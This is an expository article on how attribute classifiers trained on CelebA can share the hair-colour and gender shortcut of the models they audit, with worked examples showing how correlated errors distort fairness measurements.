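# Attribute classifiers that learn the same dataset shortcuts as the model they audit

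## Attribute classifiers, CelebA and what it means to decorrelate two attributes

An attribute classifier is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a yes or no for each property on a fixed list, such as blond hair, eyeglasses or smiling. Researchers use these networks to sort photographs and to audit other models. In an audit, the target model is the model under examination, which may be a classifier, an image generator or an image editor. The checker is the attribute classifier whose outputs the auditor treats as labels. One common audit tests whether the target model has separated two attributes that tend to occur together in its training data. The usual example is hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities, where nearly everyone with blond hair is a woman.

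Developers train an attribute classifier on labelled examples. They usually start from a network already trained to recognise something else, such as everyday objects, and give it a new last layer that produces one number f(x) per attribute for an image x. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) converts that number to a probability, and p above one half counts as a yes. If the image's label for the attribute is y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the training loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is near zero when p is close to the correct label and large when p is close to the wrong one. Training repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of images and shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

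The loss doesn't specify which part of the image the network should use to predict the label. Any pattern in the pixels that helps predict "blond" lowers the loss, whether it is in the hair or the face. The network can therefore learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) recount the case of a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals. The markers helped predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

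### CelebA and its four groups

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of ten thousand celebrities. A labelling company marked each photograph for forty yes-or-no attributes, including Blond_Hair, Male, Eyeglasses and Attractive. The paper's classifier, trained on these labels, was right about blond hair in 95% of test images and about gender in 98%.

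The label Male records how annotators perceived a face, not how the person identifies. The annotators were paid adults, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Attention IoU* that the label forces people's presentation into two values, and that it is unclear what standard CelebA's creators applied. "Blond men" on this benchmark therefore means photographs that annotators marked as both blond and male. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found that some of the marks are wrong, at rates that vary greatly between attributes.

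A group is the set of images that share one combination of attributes. Two hair values and two gender values give four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes in CelebA's official splits:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |

In the training split, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. If hair colour and gender were unrelated and the totals stayed the same, there would be about 10,200 photographs of blond men instead of 1,387. The test split contains different people but has almost the same skew (20.2% of women, 2.3% of men), so a network that guesses hair colour partly from the face will mostly guess right on the test images too. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*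 that a shortcut can stay hidden as long as the held-out images share the correlation of the training images.

### What an average accuracy hides

The groups are so unequal in size that accuracy over all images is a poor measure of performance on the smallest one. Labeling every photograph "not blond" is correct for 86.7% of the test split. A classifier that missed every blond man and made no other mistake would be 99.1% accurate.

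Recall is the more informative figure. It is the share of images with an attribute that a model recognises as having it. Work on CelebA usually reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, typically blond men. Every image in that group shows blond hair, so accuracy on hair colour there equals recall of blond hair.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to classify hair colour by minimising the average loss over all training images. Later work cites this model as the baseline. Its test accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% in the worst group, blond men, which corresponds to 74 of 180 photographs classified correctly. The 106 misclassified photographs lowered the average by only about half a percentage point.

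The same network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the 1,387 blond men, but what it learned from those men did not carry over to new ones. In another run, Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights strongly enough to stop the network from memorising individual images. Accuracy on blond men then fell to 40.4% on the training images and was 37.8% on the test images, while average accuracy stayed above 95%. Both results are consistent with a network that infers hair colour partly from the face and memorises the exceptions when it has the capacity.

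They do not prove it, since results for a group can also be poor just because the group is small. Attention maps, which mark the image regions that most affect a network's output, give more direct evidence. Serianni and colleagues compared the maps for several attributes with the map for Male, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical maps). Blond hair scored 0.72 and wavy hair 0.65, although the two are about equally correlated with gender. The difference lay mainly around the eyes and nose. This evidence is only suggestive, because the maps show which regions a network uses but not what information it takes from them.

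Plain training still fails in this way. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% for it. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) report 30.6% in *HSFM*, after discarding most of the non-blond training images to even out the two hair colours. Corrective methods now do much better. In the first paper's comparison, the best method that uses group labels during training reaches 91.0%, and the best that needs them only for a validation set reaches 90.4%. On 180 photographs, a single image changes the accuracy by more than half a point, so these two results are practically the same. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, reach 85.7% without any group labels by generating extra images for under-represented parts of the training data.

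Networks that never trained on CelebA's labels can do about as well. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 vision-language models, which learn to match web pictures with their captions and classify a face by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The best had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%. So the shortcut is avoidable, but somebody has to take steps to avoid it, and an auditor cannot assume that whoever trained a given network did.

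### Three claims under one name

Researchers who say they have decorrelated hair colour from gender may be referring to a set of images, a model's predictions or its edits. Here, H is a person's true hair colour, G is gender as annotators perceived it, and Ĥ is the hair colour the target model predicts.

**In a set of images**, decorrelation means that hair colour and gender are independent:

P(H = blond | G = man) = P(H = blond | G = woman).

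CelebA fails this condition, since 2.0% of its men and 24.2% of its women are labelled blond. It also fails for other pairs of attributes. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that the label Attractive appears on 67.91% of the training images without the label Male and on 27.93% of those with it. When images have trustworthy labels, an auditor can test the claim by counting them. Newly generated faces have no labels, so to find out whether an image generator produces blond men as readily as blond women, an auditor runs a few thousand of its outputs through the checker and counts the answers. Both the hair colour and the gender in the resulting table of groups therefore come from the checker.

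**In a model's predictions**, decorrelation means that the predicted hair colour does not depend on gender once the true hair colour is fixed:

P(Ĥ = blond | H = h, G = man) = P(Ĥ = blond | H = h, G = woman), for h = blond and for h = not blond.

Fairness researchers call this condition equalised odds. It must hold the true hair colour fixed, because a correlation between predictions and gender is not by itself a sign of a shortcut. A flawless classifier would label 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men in CelebA's test split blond, since those are the true shares. With h = blond, the condition requires equal recall for men and women. Sagawa and colleagues' network violates it by a wide margin. Its recall was 41.1% among blond men, and recall among blond women would have been above 60% even if all its other errors had fallen on them.

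This test needs the true hair colour of the person in each image. CelebA's test split provides it, with some label errors. For photographs from elsewhere, the auditor commonly uses the checker's labels instead. What is still called "recall" then becomes the share of images marked blond by the checker that the target model also marks blond. If both networks classify a blond man as dark-haired, he is left out of the recall calculation and counted as a correct prediction among the non-blond men.

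**In a model's edits**, decorrelation means that changing the hair leaves gender alone. Each edit turns an image x into a counterfactual image x′, which is meant to differ from x in one chosen attribute. If the edit turns dark hair blond, decorrelation requires that G(x′) = G(x) for each pair, so the edit must not soften the jaw or add make-up that would lead an annotator to see a woman where there was a man. No annotator has seen x′, because the editor has just created it, so the auditor applies the checker to both images and checks whether the hair output flips and the gender output stays the same.

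Classifiers have been used to judge altered faces since at least 2017. *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, a paper from that year, describes a network that alters face photographs to change the gender that software predicts from them. The paper used the same CelebA images to train both the altering network and a gender classifier, but measured the effect of the alterations with a separate commercial gender classifier.

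A result about one of these claims does not establish the others. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network on batches drawn equally from all four groups, so that hair colour and gender were independent in the sampled images. Recall among blond men rose to 83.3%, still almost ten points below the network's average accuracy of 92.9%. Serianni and colleagues varied the correlation between blond hair and Male in the training images from −0.5 to −0.1 (it works out at about −0.31 in the full training split) and found no significant change in the overlap between the two attention maps. Doing the same for wavy hair clearly reduced the overlap. They suspect that blond hair and gender are linked by some unlabelled property of the photographs that rebalancing the labels does not affect.

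A set of edited images can be balanced even when every edit is wrong. Suppose an editor receives photographs of 100 dark-haired men and 100 dark-haired women, and swaps each person's apparent gender while making them blond. The output contains 100 blond women and 100 blond men, so counting the groups would not reveal the errors. Finding them requires comparing each image with its original.

In all three tests, an audit without human labels depends on a network that can recognise blond hair on a man, which is where classifiers trained on CelebA in the ordinary way are weakest. If the network learned its attributes from CelebA, or from other photographs with the same skew, it may also have learned the correlation. It is then unclear how much its figures can tell us about the target model.

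## How a shared shortcut makes a biased model pass

A checker's mistakes can hide a bias, exaggerate it or create the appearance of one, depending on which label the checker supplies and whether it errs on the same images as the target model. Three worked examples with invented figures show the arithmetic. All of them concern blond hair and gender, and "recall" always means recall of blond hair.

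### When the checker supplies the hair colour

An auditor has photographs of 1,000 women and 1,000 men and knows each person's gender. All 2,000 people are blond, but the auditor doesn't know that and relies on the checker for hair colour. The target model marks 900 of the women and 500 of the men as blond, so its true recall is 90% for women and 50% for men, a gap of 40 points. The checker marks 950 women and 550 men as blond, including everyone the target model marks.

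| | Both mark as blond | Only the checker does | Only the target model does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 900 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 |

The auditor can only compute recall among the people the checker marks as blond. That gives 900/950 = 94.7% for women and 500/550 = 90.9% for men. The measured gap is 3.8 points instead of 40, so an auditor who tolerates a five-point difference would pass the model. The 450 blond men whom both networks miss count as correctly classified non-blond men, so the model also appears fair on the other half of the equalised-odds test.

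The checker's poor recall on men would not hide the gap on its own. Suppose it still marks 950 women and 550 men, but its misses are independent of the target model's. It then recognises 55% of the 500 men the target model finds, which is 275, so measured recall for men is 275/550 = 50%. For women it is 855/950 = 90%. The measured gap is 40 points, the same as the true gap.

The general rule takes two steps. Let C be the hair colour the checker assigns, and let H, G and Ĥ stand, as before, for true hair colour, gender and the target model's prediction. Assume that the checker has no false positives, meaning that it never marks a non-blond person as blond. Everyone with C = blond then also has H = blond, so measured recall for gender g is the share of blond people whom both networks find, divided by the share whom the checker finds:

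P(Ĥ = blond | C = blond, G = g) = P(Ĥ = blond, C = blond | H = blond, G = g) / P(C = blond | H = blond, G = g).

The numerator equals the target model's true recall times the checker's recall on the people the target model finds. Hence

measured recall = true recall × P(C = blond | Ĥ = blond, H = blond, G = g) / P(C = blond | H = blond, G = g).

For blond people of a given gender, the fraction is the checker's recall on those the target model finds, divided by its recall on all of them. If the two networks' errors are independent, the fraction is 1. In the example it is 1/0.95 = 1.05 for women and 1/0.55 = 1.82 for men. It cannot exceed 1 divided by the checker's recall, so the checker can inflate the result most in the group where its recall is lowest. If both networks learned the same shortcut, that is also the group where the target model does worst.

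An auditor who knows the recall of both networks in each group still can't tell how far their errors overlap. The target model finds 500 of the 1,000 men and the checker recognises 550, so at least 50 men must be recognised by both. Measured recall can therefore lie anywhere from 9.1% to 90.9% for men, and from 89.5% to 94.7% for women. The same four recall figures are compatible with a measured gap anywhere from −1.4 to 85.6 points.

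Errors that only partly coincide still matter. Medical researchers meet the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test, a blood culture, detects half of all typhoid cases and never gives a false positive. A new test that truly detects 80% of cases appears to detect 80% if the two err independently, but 96% if their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4. The formula gives the same answer, since at that correlation 48% of cases test positive on both, which is 96% of the 50% that the culture detects. In the hair example, a correlation of 0.4 within each gender would reduce the measured gap from 40 points to about 25.

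*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect in language models by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models on multiple-choice questions. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because a wrong answer that both gave counted as right. Models more accurate than the judge got scores that were too low. Likewise, in an image audit, a target model that has overcome the shortcut may lose marks for every blond man it recognises but the checker doesn't.

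Real checkers also have false positives, which distort the gap even when all errors are independent. If the example also includes 4,000 non-blond women and 4,000 non-blond men, and each network independently marks 5% of those women and 1% of those men as blond, measured recall is 75.2% for women and 46.7% for men, a gap of about 29 points. If the false positives coincide and the overlap among blond people is as in the table, measured recall is 95.7% for women and 91.5% for men, and the gap is again about four points.

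### When the checker counts generated faces

For an image generator the auditor wants to know what share of the women and of the men in its output are blond. Suppose that the gender labels are reliable and only the hair labels come from the checker. It recognises 95% of blond women and 55% of blond men, and wrongly marks 5% of non-blond women and 1% of non-blond men. If b is the true share of blond people in a group, r the checker's recall and f its rate of false positives, the auditor gets

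reported share = r × b + f × (1 − b).

A generator that makes exactly half of each gender blond has no correlation between hair color and gender. The checker labels 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 50% of the women blond, which is correct, but only 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 28% of the men. The audit therefore finds a 22-point gap that doesn't exist.

A developer who trusts this result might adjust the generator until both figures reach 50%. For men that requires 0.55b + 0.01(1 − b) = 0.50, so b = 0.49/0.54, or about 91%. The generator then passes even though it makes about nine in ten men blond but only half of the women. A difference in the checker's error rates between men and women is enough to cause this false pass, even if the generator's errors don't overlap with the checker's.

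The checker's error depends on b, the true share of men who are blond. Its estimate minus the true share is 0.01 − 0.46b. When 2.0% of the men are blond, as in CelebA's training split, the checker labels 2.1% of men as blond. When half are blond, its estimate is 22 percentage points too low. A checker can therefore reproduce the group sizes of the skewed data almost perfectly and still undercount the blond men made by a generator that has learned to produce them.

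Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an audit of this kind in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained image generators on CelebA, produced 10,000 images from each saved version, and labelled them with a classifier also trained on CelebA, whose accuracy averaged 91.7% across the attributes. They acknowledged that the classifier makes errors and tried to limit their effect by also labelling real validation images and reporting only the difference between the shares of generated and real images labelled with each attribute. They looked at one attribute at a time, not at pairs such as hair and gender.

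Subtracting one reported share from the other corrects only part of the error. If the error rates are the same on real and generated images, the difference between the two reported shares is (r − f) times the true difference, so subtraction cancels the false positives but doesn't correct for poor recall. With the invented figures above, a rise in the true share of blond men from 2% to 10% would be measured as a rise of 4.3 points instead of 8. The error rates may also differ between real and generated images. Zhang and colleagues found larger measured differences for attributes that come in degrees, where many images lie close to the classifier's dividing line between yes and no. On CelebA, the lowest average difference during training was 3.25 points for these attributes and 0.71 for the others. With so many images near the line, a slight change in how the classifier scores generated images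 moves many of them across it, whether or not the attribute has become more common.

### When the checker supplies the gender

This time the auditor has the same target model and the same 1,000 blond women and 1,000 blond men, but knows their hair colours and needs the checker for gender. The checker uses blond hair as a cue for "woman". The target model identifies 500 of the men as blond, and the checker labels 400 of those 500 as women and everyone else correctly. The auditor therefore sees 600 men, of whom the target model identifies 100 as blond, and 1,400 women, of whom it identifies 1,300. Measured recall is 17% for men and 93% for women, so the gap appears as 76 points instead of 40.

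A shared correlation makes this pattern plausible. A target model that associates blond hair with women's faces will mostly find those blond men who look most like the women in its training data. A checker with the same association will tend to call just these men women. Other patterns of error give quite different results:

| Blond men whom the checker calls women | Measured recall, men | Measured recall, women | Measured gap |
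|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of the 500 the target model finds | 16.7% | 92.9% | 76.2 points |
| 200 it finds and 200 it misses | 50.0% | 78.6% | 28.6 points |
| 286 of the 500 it misses | 70.0% | 70.0% | none |
| 400 of the 500 it misses | 83.3% | 64.3% | −19.0 points |

Three of the four rows involve the same number of mistakes. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives a general form of the result in the third row. It proves by counterexample that a model's output can be independent of the best guess at a person's group and still depend on the true group.

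Gender classifiers make errors that depend on other attributes. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested several on faces from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. One, InsightFace, classified 80.9% of the women with neutral descriptions as women. Among the faces of Black women, it classified 53.0% of those described as unattractive as women, and only 9.5% of those described as unhappy. Some of these faces may have been ambiguous, since a generator can draw an "unhappy woman" who doesn't clearly look like a woman. Either way, an auditor who used this classifier to compare how well a model recognises smiles in women and in men would be comparing badly mixed groups.

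The closest research on this case comes from lending. American lenders may not ask credit card or car loan applicants about their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. One such analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics pointed to evidence that the method overstates disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why the method does this.

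Their simplest example has two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 of a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%, because this method counts the 30 disadvantaged people with loans as advantaged and the 30 advantaged people without loans as disadvantaged. Neighbourhood, like hair in the invented case, affects both the decision and the guess about the group.

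In a second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, approving 80% against 70% in the rich one and 30% against 20% in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points, and the measured gap is 46. Chen and colleagues derived the error for the general case and split it into two kinds of term. One depends on how outcomes differ between the true groups among people who receive the same guess. The other depends on how outcomes differ, within one true group, between people the method confidently assigns to that group and the rest. The audit overstates the gap if all the terms raise the measured value and understates it if they all lower it. If some raise it and others lower it, the result depends on their sizes.

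The researchers then tested the method on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had reported their race. Guessing race from the census tract exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, and the exaggeration grew as the researchers required more confidence before assigning a race. At a threshold of 90%, they left 63% of applicants unclassified, and the rest came disproportionately from segregated areas. Discarding uncertain images could do similar harm in an image audit, since the blond men a checker classifies most confidently are unlikely to be typical.

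Chen and colleagues also tried a weighted estimator that uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses, so a person with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. It understated the gaps on the mortgage data. In theory, it is exact if the probabilities are correct and if the outcome and the true group are unrelated among people for whom the guess rests on the same information. An image audit seems to meet the second condition automatically, because the target model's prediction is a function of the image and the checker sees the whole image. But the recall comparison also needs the correct probability that a particular blond person is a man, and a checker that treats blond hair as evidence for "woman" gets that probability wrong.

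*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) confirms that inferring race can make a measured gap larger or smaller than the true one. The researchers linked the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, to average car insurance premiums for their postal area, age and gender. By stated race, black voters faced monthly premiums $2.66 higher than white voters. The researchers then inferred race from names and addresses. They calculated that if misclassification only mixed the groups, the gap would shrink to $1.71. The measured gap was instead $3.42, because the misclassified people also had unusual premiums for their group, which more than offset the effect of mixing. For Asian voters, the measured gap was $1.77, smaller than the true gap of $2.04.

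A larger sample doesn't help. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, studied what happens when analysts replace probabilities of group membership with the most likely group, even if the probabilities are correct. In the main simulation, the resulting confidence interval was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value 1% of the time. Such an interval accounts only for sampling variation, so it narrows around the wrong value as the sample grows.

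### Why a more accurate checker may not help

The obvious remedy is to choose the checker with the highest accuracy. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, tested whether this works. They used UCI Adult, a standard set of census records, and a target model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its recall of high earners differed by 11.49 points between men and women. They then pretended not to know the gender and trained seven classifiers to predict it from the other columns. Five of them show the pattern:

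| Gender classifier | Accuracy | Measured gap (true gap 11.49 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46% | 12.43 |
| Logistic regression, all columns | 84.29% | 14.50 |
| Support vector machine | 83.80% | 20.45 |
| Neural network | 83.35% | 10.25 |
| Logistic regression, three columns | 82.68% | 12.00 |

The least accurate of the seven classifiers gave the estimate closest to the true gap, and the most accurate came second. The support vector machine's estimate was nearly double the true gap. Two classifiers within two points of each other in accuracy can therefore give very different audits. However, seven classifiers on one dataset, with only small differences in accuracy, cannot show that accuracy is generally worthless as a guide.

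Awasthi and colleagues also proved that even the most accurate attribute classifier possible can produce a measured gap of 100 percentage points where the true gap is zero. In an invented example, a population has 200 blond people, 100 of each gender, and half of each gender have long hair. Among the 1,800 non-blond people, all the women have long hair and all the men have short hair. The target model finds blond hair only when it is long, so its recall is 50% for both genders. If hair length is the only clue to gender in the images, the most accurate gender classifier labels everyone with long hair a woman and everyone else a man, which is correct for 1,900 of the 2,000 people, or 95%. But the blond people it labels as women are exactly those whose blond hair the target model finds, so measured recall is 100% for women and 0% for men.

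What matters for the audit is which people the checker gets wrong, and an average over the whole population hardly registers it. The researchers could say more by assuming that, among truly positive people of the same gender, the mistakes of the two networks are independent. Let e_m and e_w be the shares of blond men and blond women whose gender the checker gets wrong. With equally many of both, their result becomes

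measured gap = true gap × |1 − e_m − e_w| / (1 − (e_m − e_w)²).

The multiplier is never above 1, so under this assumption the audit can only understate the gap. For a given number of errors, it understates the gap least when they all fall in one group. A checker that misgenders 20% of each group multiplies the gap by 0.6, which turns 40 points into 24. One that misgenders 40% of the men and none of the women makes the same number of mistakes but multiplies the gap by 0.71, which gives the 28.6 points in the second row of the earlier table. A developer who evens out a checker's error rates to make it fairer may therefore make it slightly worse at measuring the gap.

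The recommendation depends on the independence assumption. Awasthi and colleagues expected it to hold for the football data, where one network inferred players' nationality from their names and another predicted their wages from age and skill. They found that it clearly failed on the census records, where both models used many of the same columns. Two networks that take the same pixels as input are much more like the census models.

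### What the two networks' outputs cannot settle

An auditor cannot detect a false pass using only the outputs of the checker and the target model, however closely they are studied. Suppose the 2,000 photographs and both networks from the first case stay the same, but there are two possibilities for the true hair colors. Either everyone is blond, as the case assumed, or the checker is right, and 950 women and 550 men are blond while the remaining 50 women and 450 men are not. The networks produce the same outputs with the same confidence either way, so the table of counts is identical, and any procedure that uses only these outputs must give the same result. But the true gap is 40 points if everyone is blond and 3.8 points if the checker is right, so a procedure that reports the right gap in one situation reports the wrong gap in the other.

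If any number of the 50 women and 450 men whom neither network marks as blond may be blond, the true gap can lie anywhere from −0.9 to 44.7 points. A person could narrow this range in an hour or two by looking at those 500 photographs, but that would add information that neither network contains.

The outputs do rule out some evaluations of the networks. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) examines which evaluations of a group of classifiers are compatible with their observed agreements and disagreements, without an answer key. In the example, the networks disagree about 100 people, so they must have made at least 100 mistakes between them. Disagreement therefore proves that there are errors, but a shared shortcut makes the networks agree, and their agreement doesn't prove whether they are right.

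The same problem arises when the missing label is gender. Awasthi and colleagues constructed two populations that look the same when hair colour and gender are observed only in separate datasets. The target model has no gap in one population and a 100-point gap in the other. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, showed that this ambiguity is normal and that, without very strong assumptions, the data determine only a range of possible gaps. They developed methods to compute that range, and call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious". The range is sometimes narrow enough to be useful, for instance when all its values have the same sign.

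An auditor also cannot learn from the skewed data alone which cue is the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) considers an idealised dataset with two cues that both predict the label. Either cue could be the real feature and the other the shortcut, and the data would be the same. On the images where the cues conflict, any classifier's accuracies under these two readings add up to exactly 100%, so a classifier that does well if "blond" refers to hair does badly if it refers to faces. People know from the meaning of the word that it refers to hair.

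Adding more checkers may help, but it generally requires extra assumptions. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), a single unreliable labeller leaves a continuum of error rates and true labels that fit the data equally well, and a second labeller does not generally resolve this. In medical statistics, *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes the method of Hui and Walter, which estimates the error rates of two tests without a reference test. The method requires two populations with different disease prevalence, and it assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests err independently.

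These assumptions fail in the first case. Applying the method to its counts, with women and men as the two populations, gives a solution that fits all the counts exactly. In this solution, 94.7% of the women and 52.6% of the men are blond, the checker finds all of them, and the target model has a recall of 95% for both genders. In fact, everyone is blond and the target model misses half of the men. The method cannot find this gap because it assumes that recall is the same in both populations, and the exact fit does not reveal that the assumption is false.

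Some versions of the method allow for dependent errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests and found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates. They recommend models that permit dependence even where researchers only suspect it, but researchers using such models still need to know what form the dependence takes. One of the simulated tests was also independent of the other four, whereas an auditor whose checkers all learned from CelebA has no independent checker.

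*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) applies the idea to labels produced by AI. Several labellers can replace reference labels, even if each is biased, as long as their errors are independent once the analyst accounts for each item's true label and recorded characteristics. A shared cause of error does no harm if the analyst has recorded it, so gender could be one of those characteristics. But the analyst would also have to record the features that make two networks misclassify the same blond man, such as his face shape or hairstyle. The paper lists overlapping training data among the likely causes of errors that remain correlated.

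## Why a checker trained on the same data learns the same shortcut

Two networks trained on the same skewed photographs get the same evidence about which traits accompany blond hair. Three things can lead both networks to associate it with gender: the numbers of blond and non-blond men and women in the data, the kind of cue neural networks learn most readily, and the annotators' judgements. For blond hair in CelebA, the evidence is strongest for the group counts and weakest for the annotators' judgements.

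### The group counts are enough

CelebA's training split contains about one blond woman for every three non-blond women, but only one blond man for every 48 non-blond men. A network can lower its average loss by using this difference. Suppose the hair visible in a photograph is ten times as likely on a blond person as on a non-blond one, for men and women alike. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is blond is 76% for a woman and 17% for a man. The network that minimises the loss will therefore label the woman blond and the man not blond, even though their hair looks the same. To be labelled blond, a woman needs hair that is just over 3 times as likely on a blond person as on a non-blond one, while a man needs hair that is over 48 times as likely.

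With these group sizes, those answers are the most accurate ones possible when the hair is ambiguous. Any well-trained network will tend towards them, whether it is the target model or the checker. Clear evidence about the hair outweighs the group sizes, so the blond men most at risk of being misclassified are those in dim light or with little hair showing.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for linear classifiers in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*. Let y be the attribute to predict and s the spurious one, each either +1 or −1, and let β be the share of training images in which s = y. Each image has two blocks of numbers, z_y and z_s. The numbers in z_y are normally distributed around y, and those in z_s around s. The classifier's weights are w_y for z_y and w_s for z_s, and training minimises the expected logistic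 loss plus a penalty on large weights. Under these conditions, w_s is nonzero whenever β is greater than 1/2.

A short calculation shows why. Take a classifier that ignores the spurious block, so that w_s = 0, and let q be the average probability it gives to the wrong label. The slope of the training objective with respect to each spurious weight is then

−(2β − 1) × q.

This is negative if β > 1/2 and q > 0, so a small positive weight on the spurious features lowers the loss. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because its slope is zero at w_s = 0. The loss falls steeply if the two attributes are closely correlated and the genuine feature leaves the prediction uncertain. It falls slowly if the genuine feature nearly determines the prediction.

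The theorem assumes that the two groups with s = y are equally large, and likewise the two with s = −y, which isn't true of hair colour and gender in CelebA. It also assumes fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its own during training. But the last layer of an attribute classifier is a logistic regression on the features from earlier layers, so it has the same tendency to rely on gender if those features carry information about gender. The strength of the penalty affects how much a classifier relies on the spurious attribute, so two networks trained with different penalty strengths may rely on gender to different degrees, but changing the strength doesn't remove the tendency. In one of the paper's experiments, on CelebA photographs in which most of the smiling people were women, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 95.4% of smiling women and 70.1% of smiling men.

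### Different architectures, similar cues

Many cues may help predict a label, and the counts don't determine which of them a network will adopt. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues predicted the label equally well, then tested networks on images where the cues disagreed. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer (which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another) ten times each, from different random starting weights.

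On drawings of simple shapes, all three architectures relied mainly on colour. For the feed-forward network and the transformer, accuracy on every other cue fell to 33.3%, which is chance with three labels. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers removed ethnicity as a possible cue, the models relied most on gender.

They attribute this to networks favouring simple cues. They measured simplicity roughly, by looking for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels for each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Many more weight settings correspond to a simple rule than to a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. This applies to very different architectures, which would explain why they share the same ranking of cues.

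Later comparisons disagree about which architecture is most susceptible. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) planted a shortcut in four standard image collections. Feed-forward networks, convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNets) and transformers all scored almost perfectly on test images with the shortcut and much worse on those without it, and transformers had the largest drop. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) used Waterbirds, which consists of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat. After equally thorough tuning, the best convolutional network and the best transformer both had a worst-group accuracy of about 52%. Newer architectures did better than older ones, and results on CelebA were consistent with this.

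Networks that use the same cue need not make the same mistakes, and the overlap in mistakes is what distorts an audit. Two accurate networks will often both be right by chance, so researchers correct for this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. In the earlier example with 1,000 blond men, the target model recognised 500 and the checker recognised the same 500 plus 50 more. They were both right or both wrong on 95% of the men, compared with 50% expected by chance, so κ = (0.95 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.9.

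Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied how this overlap depends on training. They collected 82 networks that classify everyday photographs, paired a ResNet-50 with others of similar accuracy, and counted the images that only one of the two got right. The count was lowest when the second network differed only in its random starting weights. It was higher for networks with different training settings, architectures or training objectives, in that order, and highest for networks trained on other data.

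The same ordering appeared in the networks' internal features. The researchers pooled the features of two networks and counted how many of the least redundant ones a simple classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. A lower count meant that the two networks complemented each other more. The classifier needed 2,304 features on average if the networks differed only in their starting weights, 1,392 if they differed in architecture and 512 if they differed in training data.

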